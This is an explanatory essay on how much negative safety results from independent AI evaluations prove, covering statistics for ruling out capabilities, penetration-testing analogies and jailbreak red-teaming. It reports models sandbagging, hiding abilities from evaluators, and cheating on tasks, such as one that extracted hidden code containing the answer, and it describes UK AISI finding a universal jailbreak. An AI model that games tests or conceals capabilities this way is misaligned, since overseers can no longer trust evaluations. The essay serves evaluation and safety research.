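# The credibility of negative safety results from independent evaluation of AI systems

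## What a negative safety finding is and what makes it credible

A negative safety finding is a report that testers looked for a dangerous capability in an AI system, or for a way past its safeguards, and did not find one. Dangerous capabilities include breaking into computer networks, helping an amateur make a biological weapon and doing AI research without human direction. Safeguards are the refusals, filters and monitors that stop users from getting harmful help. An evaluation is a single test or measurement of a system. A dangerous-capability evaluation measures whether the system can do something harmful when testers set it up to perform as well as possible.

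Such an evaluation rarely measures the harm itself. Nobody can safely test whether an amateur could build a bioweapon with an AI system's help, so testers use proxy tasks. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, gives the example of a multiple-choice test on how to synthesise a pathogen. The testers then compare the AI system's performance with a capability threshold, the level of ability at which severe harm becomes possible.

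Three parties have a stake in the result. The developer is the company that built the system. The outside tester, or third-party evaluator, is a person or organization that tests the system but is not part of the developer. Others, such as a regulator or the public, rely on the report without having run the test.

Outside testers tend to specialise. METR, a nonprofit, measures what AI systems can do autonomously, and its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* connects this work to the risk of humans losing control of AI. Apollo Research looks for deception. Its *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports how often GPT-5 took covert actions across 24 test environments. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tests AI systems for misuse in chemistry, biology and hacking and for autonomous action, and measures how strong their safeguards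 are. SecureBio, another nonprofit, tests biological capabilities and the safeguards around them.

In September 2026, executives of six AI companies signed a White House document in which they pledged to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. The pledge is voluntary, and according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), no law requires such testing.

A negative finding usually leads someone not to act. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes safety frameworks that work in two stages. The developer first checks whether a model crosses a capability threshold. If it does, the developer has to add safeguards and assess whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A model that stays below the threshold in testing can be released without those safeguards. A positive finding gives the developer more to do. When tests showed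 that its model GPT-6 Astra was significantly better at hacking than an earlier model, OpenAI published an account before the release of how it was working to release such a model safely and what risks remained.

A negative finding can also stop further testing. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes a pilot scheme that starts with quick automated tests, followed by slower expert work if the results are concerning or surprising. If the automated tests miss a capability, the experts may never look for it. The institute lists such false negatives, in which an evaluation misses a danger that is present, among its open scientific questions. It also considers the science too young for outside evaluations to certify any system as safe.

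### Why a failure proves less than a success

When a model breaks into a test server, a second tester can confirm that it has the ability by rerunning the commands in the log. A failure is harder to interpret. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) explain in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that completing a task sets a lower bound on a model's capabilities, but failing one doesn't set an upper bound, because the model may later succeed with further training or a better harness (the software that gives a model its prompts, tools and memory). Their example is GPT-4 Turbo, which initially exploited 5% of the buffer-overflow flaws in a security benchmark, then 71% on the first attempt with a new harness.

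Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives an example of a success that can be checked. The model found a memory-corruption flaw in a widely used open-source database and built a working exploit for it. The flaw could be reproduced in several release lines, including the latest. Irregular withheld the technical details because some of the flaws it reports may still be unpatched, so only people who have those details, such as the software's maintainers, can check the result.

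Evaluators need to check successes too, because models cheat. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take humans. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) estimated about 11 hours when it counted cheating attempts as failures and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. But the cheating left traces that METR could find and describe. In one task, the model had extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

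A failed task leaves much less to inspect than a successful one. The model may lack the ability, but it may also have refused the task, run out of budget, or faced a task that nobody could solve because a file was missing. It may have underperformed on purpose, which is known as sandbagging. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) lists most of these alternatives as known reasons for a score being too low. The testers may also have made too few attempts. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, observe that current practice readily shows what a model can do but rarely gives statistically rigorous evidence of what it cannot. A reader who has only the low score cannot tell which of these causes produced it.

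Even a very thorough test may fail to detect that a system is hiding an ability. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues formally that a system which can draw every distinction its evaluator draws can behave exactly like a system that lacks the ability being tested. An argument from behaviour alone therefore has to assume that the system cooperates. The result shows what is possible in a mathematical model and does not estimate how often real systems behave that way.

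Barnett and Thiergart conclude that a failure to elicit a capability is not, on its own, strong evidence that the capability is absent. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from a security company's research lab, argues that this does not make safety tests worthless. Kaur compares two hypotheses, that a model gives harmful output on 1% of prompts or on 0.5%, and calculates that a run of 520 prompts with no harmful output carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a run with one. This is a weaker counterexample than it looks, because Kaur's own formulas imply that both runs favour the safer hypothesis. At a 1% rate, one would expect about five harmful outputs in 520 prompts, not one. Kaur also agrees that a reproduced success in eliciting a harmful output is much stronger evidence about whether the model can produce it at all than a null result is.

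Still, Kaur has a point about degree. The Frontier Model Forum lists "treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence" among common reasoning flaws. The warning is sound but too strong if taken literally, because a search that would very probably have found a danger is evidence against that danger when it finds nothing. Simple probability gives the strength of that evidence.

### How likely the danger is after a negative finding

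Let p be the chance, before the test, that the danger is present. Let s be the detection probability: the chance that the test would have found and reported the danger if it were present. Assume that the test raises no false alarms. After a negative finding, the chance that the danger is present is

**p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)]**

The probability that the danger exists despite a negative finding is the share of all cases in which the danger exists and the test misses it, divided by the share of all cases that end in a negative finding, whether correct or not.

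The detection probability is itself a product, because three things have to happen before a reader learns of a danger:

**s = (chance that the system shows its ability under test) × (chance that the testers find it) × (chance that they report it)**

Sandbagging and poor elicitation (failing to draw out the best performance a system can give) both lower the chance that the ability shows at all. To find it, the testers also need to choose the right tasks, score them correctly and make enough attempts. Whether they then report it depends on their contract with the developer and on who pays them.

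Take p = 20% and two tests, one strong and one weak. The numbers are illustrative and come from no real evaluation.

| | Strong test | Weak test |
|---|---|---|
| System shows its ability | 0.95 | 0.8 |
| Testers find it | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| Testers report it | 0.95 | 0.8 |
| Detection probability s | 0.857 | 0.32 |
| Chance of danger after a negative finding, if p = 20% | 3.4% | 14.5% |
| The same, if p = 2% | 0.3% | 1.4% |
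| The same, if p = 50% | 12.5% | 40.5% |

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 systems, 200 are dangerous. The strong test catches about 171 of them and misses 29. The 800 harmless systems also test negative, so 29 of the 829 negative findings, or about 3.5%, are for dangerous systems. The weak test misses 136 dangerous systems, which make up 14.5% of its 936 negative findings. A reader who started at 20% learns rather little from a negative finding on the weak test, although both sets of testers report that they did not find the capability.

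Because the factors multiply, s cannot exceed the smallest of them. If the weak test had perfect testers, raising that factor from 0.5 to 1, its detection probability would rise only to 0.64. The chance of danger after a negative finding would still be 8.3%, more than double the figure for the strong test. Better testers cannot make up for a system that hides its ability or a contract that keeps the result from the public.

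The multiplication is valid only if each factor is conditional on the one before. The middle factor must be the chance that testers find the ability when the system shows it, and the last must be the chance of a report once they have found something. General estimates made separately for each factor can mislead. For example, a tester may publish nearly everything it finds but face legal review of the findings that matter.

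This last factor was a practical concern for METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text. METR says that it changed no conclusions as a result of the review, and that both sides understood the review as a check for confidential material. But it also says that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so the public should not read the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". SecureBio's published principles address this risk by giving developers no authority to redact unfavourable results.

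The same METR report also shows how much a negative finding can depend on p. METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, which is a fairly important negative finding, but it called none of its own time-horizon figures a robust measurement. It based the judgement on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The reassurance therefore came largely from p, which reflects evidence outside METR's own test. Relying on that evidence may well be reasonable, but the report offers much less reassurance to a reader who distrusts the trend or OpenAI's scores.

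Under Kaur's general rule, which allows for false alarms, a negative finding multiplies the odds of danger by (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀), where q₁ is the chance that the test raises an alarm about a dangerous system and q₀ is the chance that it raises one about an acceptable system. The formula above is the special case where q₀ = 0 and q₁ = s. If a method of attack succeeds against 90% of dangerous systems and also against 90% of acceptable ones, its failure gives testers no evidence about which kind of system they tested.

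### Stating the assumptions

Few reports give a number for s. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), a slightly earlier paper by the same two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes the more modest step of stating what has to be true for s to be high. In the usual procedure, as the paper describes it, evaluators list the ways a system could cause harm, design proxy tasks for them, try to get the model to do the tasks, and trigger some action if it succeeds. If the model does badly, they infer, without stating it, that the model probably lacks the dangerous capability and is safe to deploy.

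That step, they argue, rests on at least three assumptions about an existing model:

- The evaluators have thought of all the relevant routes to harm.
- The proxy tasks are valid, in the sense that a system which fails the proxy cannot succeed at the real thing. If there is another path to the harm that does not need the skill under test, failing the proxy shows little.
- The evaluators have elicited the model's capabilities adequately.

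They find all of these easier to defend for misuse by people than for harm by an AI system acting on its own. For misuse, evaluators only need to do better than the attackers, and they can have advantages that attackers lack, such as a model without safety training. For an autonomous system, evaluators would have to come close to the limit of what the model can do, and the paper finds no current way to justify claiming that they have. Predictions about future models need further assumptions, for instance that harmless signs of a capability appear long enough before the dangerous version for someone to notice them.

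Barnett and Thiergart argue that regulation relying on evaluations should require developers to publish and justify their assumptions, and outside experts to review the justifications. If the justifications fall short, development should stop. They also hold that many of these assumptions cannot be well justified today, so the stopping rule, applied strictly, would halt development of high-risk systems even where no test had found a problem. Publishing assumptions is useful even without the stopping rule, because readers can dispute a stated assumption whichever side carries the burden of proof.

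Compared with the formula, the list has two gaps. It covers whether the ability shows and whether the testers find it, but for existing models it omits whether the testers report it. It also gives no magnitudes. To supply them, Kaur proposes a positive control, in which testers run the same test on a reference model known to have the capability and count how often the test detects it. Kaur claims that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish the resulting rate. That rate would overstate how well the test works on the system being evaluated if that system, unlike the control, behaves differently once it infers that it is being tested.

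Testers can also leave a margin for error. *Safety Cases* (2024) recommends a large one, so that a claim that a model cannot do something still holds after harnesses and tools improve. GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, has such a margin for most catastrophic harms. Models near a threshold lack it, and negative findings about these models are the most likely to decide whether a model is released.

Practice has moved somewhat towards disclosure. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for what developers should report about chemical and biological evaluations, including how the results inform decisions. In its playbook, OpenAI asks testers to state which claim a test was designed to support and what evidence shows that the result is valid. In September 2026, OpenAI amended its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to add that the absence of observed failures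 "does not establish reliability across settings".

METR went further in its report on an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR treats benchmark results as rough upper bounds on real-world capability, the inference that Barnett and Thiergart reject, because agents have so far improved fairly smoothly and have rarely done as well in the real world as on benchmarks. A model that broke this pattern would undermine that reasoning, but readers can see what the conclusion depends on. The report also has a table of key assumptions for the risk assessment, with a summary of what OpenAI asserted about each. One assumption is that OpenAI did not train the model in ways that would make METR's results misleading, and OpenAI asserted that relevant capabilities "were not artificially suppressed in the model". The table's support for this assumption is OpenAI's word, so readers should consider how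 far they trust it when estimating whether the model showed what it could do.

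## How many failed attempts it takes to rule a capability out

Even if a system performs as well as it can under test and the testers report whatever they find, whether they find a dangerous ability depends partly on how many attempts they make, because an AI system can fail a task on one attempt and complete it on the next. Testers therefore have to consider its success rate. No number of failures shows that this rate is exactly zero. Failures can only support the claim that it is below some threshold, p₀.

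Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat this claim as a one-sided hypothesis test. The tester starts by assuming that the success rate is p₀ or higher, and drops that assumption only if it would make the observed results very unlikely. If each attempt succeeds with probability p₀, independently of the others, one attempt fails with probability 1 − p₀ and n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p₀)ⁿ. By convention, "very unlikely" means a chance of 5% or less, so the tester needs

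**(1 − p₀)ⁿ ≤ 0.05**

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p₀), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

**n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p₀)**

Ruling out a success rate of 10% with 95% confidence takes 29 straight failures. Ruling out 1% takes 299, and 0.1% takes 2,995. For small rates, the number of failures needed is close to 3 divided by the rate. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three, and Kaur credits it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

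The 95% confidence means that a system with a 1% success rate would fail all 299 attempts at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that a system that fails all 299 has a 95% chance of having a success rate below 1%, because that chance also depends on how likely the dangerous capability was before the test.

The same formula gives the highest success rate consistent with n failures in n attempts, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). After 50 failures in 50 attempts, the success rate could be as high as 5.8%. After ten it could be 26%, and after three it could be 63%. The textbook margin of error, which relies on the central limit theorem, fails here. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) points out that its width shrinks to zero as the observed rate approaches 0% or 100%, "incorrectly suggesting certainty". For three failures in three attempts, it gives a success rate of 0% plus or minus 0%. Exact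 methods such as the Clopper-Pearson interval avoid this problem and need no more data.

### Attackers who can try again

Even at a 1% success rate per attempt, an attacker with 100 independent attempts has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The table applies this calculation to the highest success rate that each unbroken run of failures does not rule out.

| Attempts, all failed | Highest success rate not ruled out at 95% confidence | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at that rate |
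|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | almost 100% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 99.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 9.5% |

A tester who makes as many attempts as an attacker will make, and fails every time, has ruled out very little. To show that an attacker with 100 attempts has less than a 5% chance of success, the tester would need 5,841 straight failures, about 58 times the attacker's number of attempts.

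How much retrying helps depends on whether the attacker can recognise a success. Someone breaking into a server knows when it has worked, so 99 failures only waste time and money. Someone who asks for a laboratory protocol and gets one correct answer among 99 wrong ones may be unable to tell which is correct. The same low success rate is therefore more worrying in hacking than in biology, at least when the user is a novice.

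Real users' queries don't all have the same chance of producing a harmful output. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) give the general formula in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*: the chance of at least one harmful output across n queries is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), where pᵢ is the probability that query i produces one. They note that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. Most of the risk often comes from a few queries with unusually high probabilities, and a small test may contain none of them.

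Jones and colleagues get more information out of each failed attempt. A model that refuses a request may still have had, say, a one in 10,000 chance of answering it, and a tester can estimate that chance from the probabilities the model assigns to its possible outputs. They measured it for requests about making dangerous chemicals and biological substances, then used the ten highest values in a small test to forecast the risk over many more queries. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is a wide margin, but a count of zero successes in 900 gives no forecast. The method assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as the real ones and that attackers don't adapt to what the model does.

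### Ten attempts at a simulated network attack

For long tasks, running 299 attempts is usually impractical. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports results on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. The institute estimates that the attack would take a human 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), so 299 attempts could use about 30 billion.

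If the model's true success rate was 30%, three attempts would all have failed about a third of the time (0.7³ = 34%), and five attempts about 17% of the time. A tester who made fewer attempts could easily have reported that the model was unable to take over the network. Ten attempts also leave the rate very uncertain. The exact 95% confidence interval for 3 successes in 10 attempts is about 7% to 65%, and if the true rate was 7%, ten attempts would all fail about half the time.

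UK AISI gave four earlier models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.3-Codex, only five attempts each at the full budget. Five failures rule out only success rates above 45%. The institute also counted the steps each model completed. Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. These averages are better evidence of a gap between the two models than the number of finished attacks, because ten failures by Opus 4.6 are compatible with a success rate of up to 26%.

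Testers can also split a long task into milestones, start the system from a prepared state at each one, and see whether it reaches the next. Phuong and colleagues introduced this method in 2024. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) calculate what testers can conclude when every attempt fails. In their example, the task has four milestones and the system has failed ten times at each. The testers want to be 97.5% confident that the system has at most a 1% chance of completing the whole task in real use.

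The answer depends on whether the system keeps its progress after a failure. If every failure sends it back to the beginning, it needs four successes in a row, and the record supports the claim for up to 169 attempts, where an attempt is one try at one milestone. If it keeps the milestones it has passed, it needs only four successes in total, and the record supports the claim for only 10 attempts. When each milestone has the same small success rate p, the chance of finishing within B attempts is roughly Bp⁴ if failures erase progress and (Bp)⁴/24 if they don't. The second grows much faster with B. Network intruders are probably closer to the second case, since a stolen password usually still works after a later step fails.

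Both figures assume that the system is never more likely to succeed at a milestone in real use than from the prepared state in the test. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues state that the test does not check this assumption.

### Designing the test before seeing the results

Requiring zero successes is simple, but it often fails to clear acceptable systems. A system whose true success rate is 0.5%, half of a 1% threshold, gets through 299 attempts without a success only about 22% of the time, according to *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026). The test would fail to clear it the other 78% of the time. A tester can reduce these failures by allowing a success or two and making more attempts. With one success allowed, a 1% threshold needs 473 attempts.

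The tester has to choose between these designs in advance. Suppose a tester plans 299 attempts, sees one success, and then continues to 473 to try to pass under the more lenient rule. A system with a success rate of exactly 1% now has two ways to pass, which raises its chance of passing from 5% to about 7.6%.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive exact tests for any number of successes, and curves showing how often each test gives the right answer. They also adapt the sequential probability ratio test, in which the tester checks after every attempt whether the evidence is strong enough to stop. The test's error rate accounts for this repeated checking. They report that it needs up to 40% fewer attempts on average when the capability is absent. They must be comparing it with fixed-size tests that allow some successes, because ruling out a 1% success rate at 95% confidence takes at least 299 attempts,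 even if all of them fail.

Their work also covers testing many capabilities at once. If a tester checks ten capabilities separately, each at 95% confidence, and all ten are at the threshold, the chance of wrongly ruling out at least one is about 40%. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% error by the number of capabilities. With ten capabilities and a 1% threshold, this raises the number of failed attempts needed for each capability from 299 to 528. They also derive a correction based on a method by Simes. A tester who clears the system only if all ten tests are clean needs no correction, because a system with any capability at the threshold has at most a 5% chance of passing the test for that capability.

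Their most striking claim is that several widely cited evaluations with negative findings are statistically underpowered, with too few attempts for the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. The abstract, on the website of the machine-learning conference ICML, does not name these evaluations or give their sample sizes, so readers cannot check the claim from it. The claim is arithmetically plausible, since any evaluation with ten attempts per task is too small for a threshold below 26%.

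Kaur compares eight public test suites, which mostly send a model harmful requests and count the harmful answers. They therefore test safeguards more than abilities, but the same formula applies. Seven of the eight have at least the 299 prompts needed to rule out a 1% rate of harmful answers. The largest has 2,100, fewer than the 2,995 needed to rule out a rate of 0.1%. A model that answers one harmful request in 1,000 would have a 59% chance of giving no harmful answers on AdvBench, which has 520 prompts.

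### A null result from a laboratory trial

Sample size matters just as much in studies of whether AI helps people. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on tasks that together resemble building a virus from a known genetic sequence. One group of 76 could use the internet but not AI, while the other 77 could use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) switched off.

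The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people in the AI group completed all three (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

This differs from a run of failed attempts by an AI system, because some novices succeeded in both groups. The trial found no clear difference between novices with AI and novices without it, but with only nine successes in total, it was unlikely to detect a difference unless it was very large. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Given the rates they saw in the internet group, they calculate that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

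A statistical model of all five tasks in the trial, fitted after the results were seen, estimates that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Other results point weakly the same way. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group, which just missed statistical significance. When the tasks were divided into 22 steps, the AI group was ahead on 21. These analyses are partly exploratory, so they are better evidence that the true effect may be positive than of how large it is.

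If the pooled model is right, the trial makes it unlikely that mid-2025 models multiplied a typical novice's chance of success on such a task by more than about 2.6. That is useful evidence against a tenfold increase, which would have been very alarming, but it doesn't rule out a modest benefit or even a doubling. The trial is also weak evidence of the best the models could have done, because participants had four hours of training in using AI and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the models to analyse. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk". By October 2026, anyone who cites the trial as evidence about current systems is relying on results from models that are more than a year old.

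### Where the arithmetic stops applying

These calculations all assume that attempts are independent, and often they are not. Running more attempts reduces the chance that a capable model failed every time by bad luck, but it doesn't help when one cause makes every attempt fail. If a missing file makes the task impossible, or the model sandbags throughout, 299 failed attempts provide no more evidence than one.

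Partial dependence is more common. Test writers often produce many prompts from a few templates, and a model that refuses one prompt is likely to refuse its near-copies. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between results within a template. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, AdvBench's 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones. Kaur argues that an expert who sends 100 messages, adapting each to the last reply, has run only one trial. For a second independent trial, someone, ideally a different person, would have to start from the beginning.

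The test also has to resemble the use readers care about. Repeated failure on one set of tasks puts no upper limit on the success rate for a different set unless there is some reason to think the two are alike. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, study when passing some tests can support a guarantee about a whole family of tasks. They find that when the tests come from several environments, the number of samples needed depends on a statistical measure of how much those environments differ. In practice, few evaluators can describe the full family of tasks, let alone sample from it. This is probably partly why *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes current tests as "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability".

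A negative finding can be more informative when the test is easier than real conditions. UK AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders, and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms. Success there is less impressive than a real break-in, but a system that cannot take over an undefended network is unlikely to do better against a defended one.

Finally, the limit on the success rate holds only for the exact model version, tools and budget tested. In April 2026, Mythos Preview failed to complete UK AISI's second simulation, "Cooling Tower", an attack on an industrial control system. The institute cautioned that this did not necessarily show weakness against such systems, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary IT parts of the network. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version of Mythos Preview,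 which the institute tested in May, completed "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts and "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10. The rise from 3 to 6 on "The Last Ones" could easily be chance. On "Cooling Tower", a model with a 30% success rate would fail ten times in a row only about 3% of the time, so if the April version also had ten attempts, the newer version was very probably better. Even 299 failures by the April version would not have ruled out success by the newer one.

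## What red-teaming and penetration testing show when they find nothing

Computer-security testers had to interpret failed attacks long before anyone tested an AI system's safeguards. A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a computer system within an agreed scope. Red-teaming is broader, with testers playing an adversary and trying to make a system fail or misbehave. CSO Magazine (2003) traces the practice to the 1970s, when members of the US military filled hotel rooms with communications equipment and tried to break into systems run by other military groups. A few companies outside defence took it up in the 1980s.

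### The steps of a penetration test

The US standards agency NIST divides a penetration test into planning, discovery, attack and reporting. During planning, managers approve the test and agree on its goals and rules with the testers. The rules limit testers to the machines in scope, and can also ban certain tools, restrict the work to certain hours, or require testers to stop before they cause damage. A real intruder doesn't have to follow any of these rules. Some clients let testers attack only a copy of the system, and NIST warns that testers may then miss vulnerabilities because copies usually differ from the live version.

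The plan also specifies the assumed attacker, which determines what the testers know at the start. Testers playing an outsider get little more than a range of network addresses and have to find the rest in public sources. Testers playing an insider start behind the firewall, usually with an ordinary employee's access and information, and sometimes with an administrator's. If testers playing an outsider fail to get in, the client still doesn't know what a dishonest employee could do.

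In the discovery phase, the testers scan for machines they can reach and compare the software on them with databases of known flaws and with their own knowledge. They then attack, trying another flaw if they cannot exploit the first. A successful attack often gives them only partial access, so they go back to discovery from their new position. They stop when they reach the goal or run out of time.

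The testers keep logs throughout. Their final report generally describes the vulnerabilities they found, rates the risk and advises the client on repairs. If they found nothing, this report is almost empty. When testers try to trick staff into giving away passwords, NIST says the report should cover the tactics that failed as well as those that worked. A list of failed tactics would be just as useful in any other clean report, because it shows what the testers tried.

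### Why a clean report depends on the testers

When testers fail to break into a system, their skill and who paid them matter a great deal, whereas a successful break-in proves that a flaw exists regardless of either. In *About Penetration Testing* (2007), Matt Bishop, a computer scientist at the University of California, Davis, argued that testers who find nothing can say at most that they looked for particular flaws and did not find them, not that the system has none. He also argued that a test is most valuable when it starts from a detailed analysis of the threats and the likely attackers, because the testers then know which flaws to look for.

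According to Geer and Harthorne's *Penetration Testing*, a break-in falsifies the hypothesis that a system is secure. To falsify the hypothesis that it is insecure, testers would need a complete list of the ways it could be insecure and would have to check every one.

Password testing shows what testers can establish when they have a complete list of things to try. Systems usually store a scrambled version of each password, and a tester can scramble guesses in the same way until one matches. There are about 217 billion combinations of one to eight lowercase letters. A tester who tries them all without a match has shown that the password is not among them, regardless of how motivated the tester was. But nobody has a list of all the ways into a company network, or of all the messages that might get an AI system to give harmful help, so testers have to choose what to try, and readers have to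 judge how well they chose.

Skill affects the choice between manual and automated testing. NIST notes that manual work can find new or obscure vulnerabilities that automated scanners miss, but much more slowly. *Understanding Hackers' Work* (Happe and Cito, 2023) states that a chronic lack of skilled penetration testers prevents sufficient testing of software. One response is to set standards for the testers, as the UK's National Cyber Security Centre does for government and critical infrastructure through its *CHECK penetration testing* scheme.

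*Penetration Testing and Low-Cost Freelancing* reports that creative testers often spend a long time on an unusual exploit and have too little left for the rest of the system, so even good testers can easily report different flaws. The article also says that a test usually costs from $1,000 to more than $100,000. Two clean reports may therefore represent very different amounts of work. A client could measure some of this variation by planting known flaws in a copy of the system and counting how many each team finds.

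### Buying a test in order to pass it

Clients do not always want penetration testers to succeed. *The Validity of Penetration Tests* (Michel, 2017) describes companies that need a test to satisfy the payment-card industry's security standard or FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies. Michel values the market that FedRAMP opened at $80 billion, the federal IT budget when the programme began. A company that wants access to this market but doesn't much value security has a reason to buy the narrowest test it can pass. It also selects and pays its own auditor, a conflict of interest that exists in AI testing too.

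The easiest way to get a clean report is to restrict the scope of the test. In one extreme case Michel describes, testers received only two network addresses from which to judge the security of an entire cloud infrastructure. He also writes that short timelines often keep testers from taking over a whole network, and that companies with accredited systems are frequently confused when testers with a wider scope later break into them.

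Michel gives no figures for how often this happens, and he worked for a penetration testing company, which had a commercial interest in wider tests. But it can happen without bad faith because, as he points out, the person who sets the scope may not know everything that is running on the network. A reader of a clean report can check for the problem by asking some of Michel's questions: what the client left out of scope and why, how many hours the testers worked, and whether they ran out of time.

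Testers on a flat fee earn the same whether or not they break in, and a client who wants to pass may be more likely to rehire them if they fail. A bounty pays only for success. When several teams compete for it, each also has a reason to try approaches the others may have missed.

### Red-teaming the safeguards of AI systems

A tester of AI safeguards supplies the attack but otherwise works with much the same product that users get, with the filters and monitors switched on. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, by contrast, the tester has to assemble much of the system being tested. The most serious result of a safeguard test is a universal jailbreak, a single attack pattern that gets past the safeguards on many different requests.

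UK AISI found a jailbreak in GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in spring 2026. According to the system card, OpenAI's account of its tests of the model, the jailbreak produced forbidden content for every malicious hacking query OpenAI had supplied. It also worked over several turns when the model was acting as an agent. Expert red-teamers needed six hours to develop it. OpenAI then made several changes to the safeguards, but UK AISI could not check whether the final set worked because the version OpenAI provided had a configuration problem.

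If UK AISI had stopped after five hours, it would presumably have reported that it had found no universal jailbreak. The calculation for repeated attempts also works for hours. Suppose that a team has a constant chance of finding a bypass in each hour, and that finding one takes m hours on average. The chance that it finds nothing in t hours is then

**e^(−t/m)**

If a team takes six hours on average to find a flaw, a two-hour test would find nothing 72% of the time and a six-hour test 37% of the time. Reducing the chance of a miss to 5% would take 18 hours, three times the average. A 40-hour test that finds nothing therefore rules out, at 95% confidence, only averages below about 13 hours.

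The real chance of success is unlikely to be constant, because testers try their easiest ideas first and learn how the system reacts as they go. Even if it were constant, one success after six hours would be compatible with an average time to success anywhere from about 1.6 to 237 hours. The GPT-5.5 result proves that a bypass existed in the version tested, but is poor evidence of how long the next team would need.

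The six hours are also hard to convert into a level of protection. A break-in at one company usually works only there, whereas anyone with access to the same AI model may be able to reuse a universal jailbreak. Later attackers may therefore not need the six hours the experts spent. But a developer that learns of the jailbreak can change the safeguards for all users of its service at once. OpenAI also reviews accounts whose activity crosses certain risk thresholds and may suspend them. If the testers' accounts are exempt from suspension, the testers have an easier task than a criminal would.

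OpenAI also describes campaigns in which other outside experts attacked the safeguards of GPT-5.5. In the biological campaigns, testers got harmful answers from the model itself through sustained effort, but a separate classifier identified the relevant high-priority jailbreaks. OpenAI reports that the final launch configuration blocked every high-severity jailbreak that the biological and hacking campaigns found and verified. This is good evidence that the repairs worked against known attacks, but much weaker evidence about new ones, especially as OpenAI gives neither the number of testers nor the hours they worked.

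The biology nonprofit SecureBio reported that pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 consistently recognised high-risk prompts and refused to give detailed practical help. SecureBio did not systematically test whether anyone could get past the refusals, so this is not a negative finding about jailbreaks. It said it was still uncertain how the safeguards would hold up against a highly motivated user.

### What an unclaimed prize would show

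OpenAI has offered bounties for universal jailbreaks of its biological safeguards. The *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered a top prize of $25,000 to the first person to get answers to all ten biological and chemical safety questions with a single jailbreak prompt, and $10,000 to the first team to do so with several prompts. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) kept the top prize at $25,000 but required answers to only five questions. In July 2026, OpenAI made the bounty a continuing private programme and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000.

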